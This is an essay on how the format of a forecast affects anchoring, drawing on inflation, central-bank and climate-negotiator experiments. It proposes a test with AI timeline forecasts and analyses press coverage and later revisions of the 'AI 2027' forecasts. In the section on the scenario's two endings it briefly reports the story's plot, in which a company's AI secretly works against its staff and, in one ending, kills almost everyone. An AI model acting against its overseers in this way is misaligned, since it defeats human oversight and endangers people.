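| One number | 86% |
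| Four quarterly numbers | 77% |
| One value on a graph | 62% |
| Four quarterly values on a graph | 47% |

The hardest version had little more than half the pull of the easiest. Yet people who saw the harder versions did not report more uncertainty about their new estimates. They seem to have stayed closer to their first answer because the forecast was awkward to use, not because they learned it was unreliable.

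Information about reliability had a different effect. For each additional miss in a forecaster's record, people expected about 0.17 more misses in ten of their own predictions. A count of past errors is easy to understand, and it made people less sure, as it should. So when a format weakens the pull of one figure without making people less sure, confusion is a likely cause. This is only a rough test, because in theory confusion should also make people somewhat less sure. A small change also might not show up on a scale from 0 to 10.

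The Bank of England results give some support to both explanations, awareness of uncertainty and confusion. The 90% fans weakened the pull by 0.03 points and widened people's ranges, which fits greater awareness of uncertainty. But the 70% fans weakened the pull by the same amount without clearly widening the ranges. If awareness of uncertainty were the only cause, the fans that widened the ranges more should also have weakened the pull more. Confusion is plausible because only half of the public could read a probability from a fan chart in the first part of the study. The estimates are too small and imprecise to determine how much each cause contributed.

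In the laboratory economy, people in groups copied less and expected larger errors when they saw the band, so they had probably taken in some of the uncertainty. People who were alone copied much less but did not become clearly less sure, which looks more like what Beckmann and colleagues found.

### Officials at the Paris climate conference

More detail doesn't always weaken the pull of one figure. For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (2017), Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers at the 2015 climate conference in Paris, more than half of them active negotiators. The policymakers gave probabilities for four ranges of warming by 2100. They then saw what 30 climate models predicted for a particular path of emissions, and gave new probabilities for that path.

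All the officials saw a box that covered 90% of the models' estimates, with a line at the mean. Some also saw a dot for each model outside the box, and others saw a dot for every model. The version with every dot was the busiest, but officials rated it slightly more informative than the plain box, and it made them more likely to move towards the models' forecast in three of the four temperature ranges. Complexity therefore doesn't always weaken a forecast's pull.

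The results probably differ because Beckmann and colleagues made readers do extra work to get the same number, whereas the dots required no calculation and let officials see that most models agreed. The dots made no difference to a comparison group of MBA students, so the officials' result may not apply to other readers.

The officials' new probabilities stayed closer to their earlier ones than to the models' forecast, and 18% of the officials didn't change theirs at all. Negotiators moved less than the other policymakers, perhaps because they were reluctant to depart from their countries' positions. Officials with firm views about AI may likewise give a published forecast too little weight, and a format that weakened its pull would then lead them to give it even less. Bosetti and colleagues did not test a point forecast, so their results can't show whether presenting a range made a difference.

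### A direct test with AI forecasts

None of these experiments used a forecast about AI. A direct test would need at least two forecasts of when the same well-defined milestone will be reached, one early and one late. Beckmann and colleagues used real forecasts from professionals at the two ends of a survey. Researchers could choose forecasts the same way from a panel such as LEAP, whose members all answer the same question.

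To decide how far apart the forecasts should be, the researchers could follow Jacowitz and Kahneman, who first collected estimates from a group that had seen no figure. They set their low and high figures at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. They also converted later estimates into percentiles of the same answers. An AI study that did this could combine results for milestones that people expect decades apart.

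Each reader would see one forecast in one of four formats:

- the median year in plain text
- the median year as a mark on a timeline with labels seven years apart
- a sentence with three dates and the probability of arrival by each
- a cumulative curve

The timeline is a control for confusion because it is harder to read than the plain year but contains no information about uncertainty. If it lowers the index as much as the curve does, the curve's effect probably has little to do with uncertainty.

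A stronger check is to vary the uncertainty within the same format. Some readers of the sentence and the curve would see a narrow distribution, and others a wide one with the same median. Readers who understood the distribution should move their estimates further towards the narrow forecast and give a wider range after the wide one, whereas those who were only confused would respond to both the same way.

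| What to measure | What to ask | Sign that the format works |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | By what year is there an even chance that the milestone will have arrived? | A lower index than for the plain year, and a lower one for the wide distribution than for the narrow one |
| Range | Which year has a 1 in 10 chance of being too late, and which has a 1 in 10 chance of being too early? | A wider range after the wide distribution |
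| Decision | Would you fund a five-year programme that is worthless if the milestone arrives before it ends? | Choices that depend on the chance of arrival within five years |
| Recall after a week | What do you remember about the forecast? | More than one date, or a date with its probability |
| Retelling | How would you describe the forecast to a friend in one sentence? | More than one date, or a date with its probability |

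The range question is more exact than asking for bounds that will "almost certainly" contain the answer. It should have no default answer, and readers need to be able to answer "never" for the late end of the range. The researchers should compare medians rather than means, because they can rank "never" as later than any date but can't average it.

The decision is worth including because people's estimates can change without their actions changing. *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) found large anchoring effects on judgements, but treatment choices did not differ between people who had seen a high number and those who had seen a low one. An AI forecast could similarly shift readers' estimated dates by years without affecting how they would spend money.

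The test would have to be large. Suppose readers' answers are roughly bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 10 years. Researchers would then need about 550 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the index from 0.56 to 0.38, as in the invented case. Detecting a fall from 0.56 to 0.50 would take about 4,900 per group, because the difference would be one year instead of three, and detecting a third of the difference requires nine times as many people. If the effect is as small as it was for inflation, a study with a few hundred people would probably miss it.

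Researchers would need fewer participants if they asked for an estimate both before and after people read the forecast, because they could measure how far each person moved. But people who have just committed to a date may be reluctant to change it, and people rarely write down a date before reading a news story. Researchers could ask a random half of the readers for an estimate beforehand and check whether being asked first changes the result.

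The week's delay matters because readers may understand a distribution when they see it but later remember only its median. Researchers should first ask people what they remember, without showing them any dates, and then ask for their estimate again. If the distribution lowers the index on the first day but not a week later, its effect did not last.

Two people who don't know which format each reader saw would record whether the reader's one-sentence retelling contains a single year, several dates or a probability. The researchers could then show these sentences to readers who haven't seen the original forecast, and calculate the index again. They should also run the retelling task with journalists, who have to write for an editor and fit a headline.

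## What the press kept of the AI 2027 team's forecasts

Nobody has yet run a test like this, but one team has published AI forecasts in several of these formats at once, and journalists have covered them since. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, released *AI 2027*, which had a year in its title, a story with two endings, a side panel of numbers, and research pages with full distributions. News coverage can't show how much this changed readers' own estimates, but it does show which parts journalists repeated.

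### What the team published in April 2025

The story starts in mid-2025 with unreliable AI agents. During 2027, AI takes over the coding at the leading American company, then takes over the rest of its research, and becomes superintelligent by about the end of the year.

The research pages were much less definite. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gave probability distributions for when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

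| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

Anyone who read this table would be unlikely to conclude that the team was predicting 2027. But the table doesn't include a forecast from Kokotajlo, who was the source of the year in the title. The forecasts on this page came from its two authors and from FutureSearch, so readers who looked for the distribution behind the title found other people's forecasts. Jurkovic and the FutureSearch forecasters didn't write the scenario.

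The main graph on that page assumed no large catastrophe, no serious supply disruption, and no slowdown by governments or companies. The forecasts in the table also accounted for outside influences such as geopolitics, so readers can't easily tell whether those forecasts allow for a government slowdown.

The team also explained the year in words. A footnote on the scenario's front page, quoted by a commenter in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, described the story as "something like our mode" and put the median for AGI somewhat later. Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, launched it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one faster than about 80% of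 the possibilities.

The footnote and the launch post can both be right, though they seem to disagree. One co-author later explained that each of them considered roughly 2027 the single most likely year for the superhuman coder to arrive. Each gave at least a 20% chance of it arriving by then, and Kokotajlo gave nearly 50%. The scenario was therefore close to the middle of Kokotajlo's distribution and near the fast end of some of his colleagues'.

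According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI in April 2025 was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The team defines AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks.

### Why the title had 2027 in it

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had been 2027 since December 2022. He moved it to 2028 two months before AI 2027 was published, too late to rewrite the scenario easily.

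Someone defending the choice in an online discussion gave another reason why the story and the median differ. A person might expect a project to take six months but list steps that add up to only four, leaving two months for delays that nobody can name in advance. Similarly, a story in which every step goes as expected will finish before the median, as can a model run with every input set to its median.

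Lifland described a different problem in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview about the scenario. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include one, even though the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. A scenario written this way is therefore too uneventful. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more surprises, though critics could then have called each one far-fetched.

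The team surveyed its members to choose the title. Kokotajlo ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. He has since written that, of his three favourites, only the third would have been better than the title they used.

*Comments on AI 2027*, a critique from April 2025, objected that by the AI 2027 team's own beliefs their warning would be "falsified immediately before it is needed". Their figures support this objection, since the chance that 2027 would end without a superhuman coder was a little over 50% for Kokotajlo and as high as about 80% for others. One AI 2027 author replied that he sympathised with the worry about losing credibility, and that perhaps they should have made the story longer.

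Another commenter thought the year hardly mattered, because nobody would hold the title against the team if AI had made dramatic progress by the end of 2027, and "AI 2029" would have been no better if it hadn't. This leaves out intermediate cases, such as AI improving steadily through 2027 and a superhuman coder arriving in 2030, Lifland's median. People who had dismissed the warning at the start of 2028 would then have lost two years of preparation.

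### Two endings with the same early dates

The two endings split late in 2027. Staff at the leading company have found signs that its AI is working against them, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company keeps racing, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which turns out to work.

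Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote a second ending because it wanted to work out what success would look like and worried that a single ending would make it seem more confident than it was. The second ending conveys uncertainty about the outcome but almost none about the timing, because both endings share the same fast start. The team tried to write an ending with a longer slowdown, but couldn't find one in which the politics seemed realistic.

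Some of the early coverage reflected this design. In 2025, Ross Douthat, host of the New York Times podcast Interesting Times, told listeners that by 2027 "some kind of machine god may be with us", bringing either a strange utopia or a threat to kill us all. He kept both outcomes and the word "may", but he gave only one date, and hearing about both endings would not have given listeners a second one.

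Cityview (2025), a local paper in Des Moines, was less careful. It told readers that by 2027 AI assistants "will be" thinking and acting at 100 times human speed, and it presented a line from the story, about humans realising that they are obsolete, as a finding for that year. A reader could not tell from those sentences that they came from a scenario.

### The January 2026 coverage

At the end of December 2025 the team published a new forecasting model with later dates, which several outlets reported as a postponed doomsday. Inc's article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), opened with the claim that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, that is roughly when an American company has just built a superhuman coder. Superintelligence comes later that year, and humanity dies in only one of the endings, in 2030.

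According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, April 2027 is also the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction" to the team. The team was therefore much less sure of the ending than of the events before it, but Inc opened with the ending.

Ord's impression is that people hear a named year as a deadline. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) gives this some support, since its headline uses the word "deadline". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) had the subtitle "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End". Both describe a revised distribution as if an event had been rescheduled. They are evidence about headline writers, but readers may have been more sceptical.

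The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* was more careful. It called 2027 the "most likely year" for AI to automate coding, which correctly describes a mode, and made clear that AI destroys humanity in only one of the possible outcomes. It also reported that Kokotajlo now expected "around 2030" and that a lot of uncertainty remained. But it gave no interval and didn't mention that a slowdown could change the dates.

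Kokotajlo had written that at the time he told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The Independent's article kept both the date and the uncertainty of this short forecast, but its bullet-point summary left out the uncertainty. In the summary, the article's "most likely year" became what the project had "initially predicted", and the bullet about Kokotajlo mentioned only that progress had been slower than expected.

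The Independent also contrasted the original 2027 with a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. The table compares that shift with the change in the authors' own medians for AGI. It treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year, as the team does in its records.

| What is compared | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
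| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years |
| The scenario's date for superintelligence and the new model's | 2027 | 2034 | about 7 years |

The last row makes the change look two or three times as large as it was. A reader who subtracted 2027 from 2034 would get a delay of seven years, though The Independent did report "about" three years, which was close to the actual change.

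### What the authors corrected and conceded

AI Futures Project replied in January, listing three errors in the press coverage. The first was implying that the team had been confident about 2027, which it attributed to The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror. The second was comparing the mode of an older forecast with the new model's output at median inputs. The third was confusing the model's default output with Kokotajlo's own view. It found the second and third errors in The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror.

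The third complaint only loosely fits The Independent, which attributed 2034 to the team's model and reported Kokotajlo's "around 2030" separately. Inc made the mistake more clearly by saying that Kokotajlo himself now forecast superintelligence for 2034, but the team didn't list Inc under this error.

Besides changing the model's default settings, the team added a paragraph to the scenario's foreword explaining that they had never been confident about 2027. They also conceded that the second error was easy to make, because they hadn't reported their new mode or their old medians very prominently. Other people besides the journalists had been confused too.

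This concession explains much of the coverage. Measuring the change correctly required comparing the same person's median for the same milestone at two dates. The easiest old figure to find was the one in the title, and the easiest new figure was the one the website displayed first, so several journalists compared those two. The team had published the right information but had put different kinds of number in the most visible places.

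The AI 2027 team's correction included a history of their AGI medians. Kokotajlo's fell from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, then started to rise in 2025. (The first two are reconstructed from probabilities he had given for 2040.) These changes are a good reason not to rely on any one of the years. But the history gives only medians, because the team has more past data for them than for any other statistic, so it doesn't show how wide the earlier distributions were.

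### The revisions of 2026

The team's forecasts then reversed direction. The table gives the team's medians for the Automated Coder, the milestone that replaced the superhuman coder.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cites faster growth in METR's time horizons as a reason for the April change. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of their current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him.

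Kokotajlo's median moved two years in about seven months, but all three of his medians lie inside his August 80% interval, which ran from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's three medians also lie inside his August interval, which was much wider. Readers who knew the intervals would have had less reason to think the forecasters kept changing their minds.

Two small sites reported the April revision accurately but led with the medians. AI Productivity introduced them as "the headline number", and included both forecasters and the definition of the milestone. gentic.news' *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding* also labelled Kokotajlo's figure as a median. The team's own text had given only medians and put the distributions in charts and links, so neither site had to remove a range.

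The April text didn't state a condition either, so journalists could hardly have repeated one. In August, Lifland and colleagues clarified that their forecasts assumed AI development would go as fast as technically feasible.

The January story was still circulating after these revisions. On 12 October 2026, Voss (2026) reported on a small news site, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, that Kokotajlo had revised his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January. His medians were 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026, and the team had since moved its forecasts earlier twice. Labelling a figure as a median normally prevents confusion, but Voss applied the label to two dates that were not Kokotajlo's medians. Voss also wrote that the scenario "gave AGI a deadline".

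In November the team moved its dates again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive, roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now expected it in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

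The full headline added "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". It gave the year but left out the condition and the range of dates the authors' methods pointed to, from February 2027 to mid-2028. The body of the post included the condition, in brackets after the main forecast, and a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

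The missing condition, that AI development does not slow down, matters more than usual here because the team wanted companies to pause or slow development, followed by an international agreement. If that happened and 2027 passed without a Superhuman AI Researcher, people who remembered the headline would think the forecast had been wrong, even though its condition had not been met. The words "after all" also suggest that 2027 was the team's original prediction, a reading the team had objected to in January. A headline such as "Without a slowdown, AI will probably automate AI research in 2027" would have kept both the condition and the urgency.

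### A distribution that was too narrow

The November update also showed a weakness in the distributions themselves. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They had updated their model less than three months earlier, and even its most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

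One surprise of this kind doesn't prove the model was bad, since outcomes with a 4% chance should happen 1 time in 25. The 1.7 is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and the share due to AI was a guess. If the true speed-up was much smaller, the model was more accurate than it seems.

Still, the result should reduce people's trust in the model. Suppose someone was 80% sure that the model, which gave the speed-up a 4% chance, was right, and put the other 20% on a wider distribution that gave it a 20% chance. After the speed-up, their probability that the model was right would fall to 0.8 × 0.04 ÷ (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.2), or 44%. The authors also concluded that something in the model was wrong, though they couldn't establish what.

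The team's earlier models had erred in the other direction. In April 2025 one of them gave Lifland a median of 2027 for the superhuman coder and an 80% interval that ended in 2039. Within weeks, after feedback, he revised the median to 2029 and the end of the interval to 2052. Lifland and Jurkovic later found a bug in their other model that had shifted its median by about nine months. A model's interval covers the uncertainty in its inputs, but not the chance that the model has a bug or the wrong structure.

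The AI 2027 team knew this, so it also published wider "all-things-considered" forecasts. The 4% came from the model alone. Even a faithful report of the model's full distribution in August would have given readers too little warning of what the team believed by November. Showing the whole distribution can correct a reader's impression of what the forecaster thinks, but it doesn't correct the forecaster's own overconfidence.

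### What the year gained and cost

AI 2027 attracted a great deal of attention, and one of its defenders doubted that it would have attracted as much under another title. But there may be reasons other than the year. Lifland thinks Alexander's rewriting was probably a very large part of the scenario's success, and Kokotajlo was already known for a 2021 forecast that had held up well. Nobody released the same story under the title "What Superintelligence Looks Like", so the effect of putting the year in the title is unknown.

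The harm is equally hard to measure. Journalists were still using 2027 as the starting point for Kokotajlo's views 18 months after publication, and few gave a range. But the team's list contains only articles with mistakes, and some of the other examples come from very small sites, so these examples can't show what share of the coverage was accurate. They do show that intervals running past 2050, a footnote and a second ending did not stop national newspapers from leading with one year. Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether those additions helped.

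One clear advantage of the dated story was that people could start grading it almost immediately. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numbers for 2025 with what happened. In the scenario, the best score on a coding test reached 85% by mid-2025, while the actual best was 74.5%. The leading company's annual revenue reached $18 billion in the scenario, and OpenAI's reached about $20 billion. Overall, the quantities they measured were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace.

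The scenario's rapid takeoff runs from 21 to about 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The grade was uncertain. Time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on the graph the team originally shared, which contained an error. By August 2026 the team put overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Even from a rough grade, the team could learn something about its forecast within a year. Lifland's published interval for the arrival of the superhuman coder, from 2026 to after 2050, was compatible with almost anything that could have happened in 2025.
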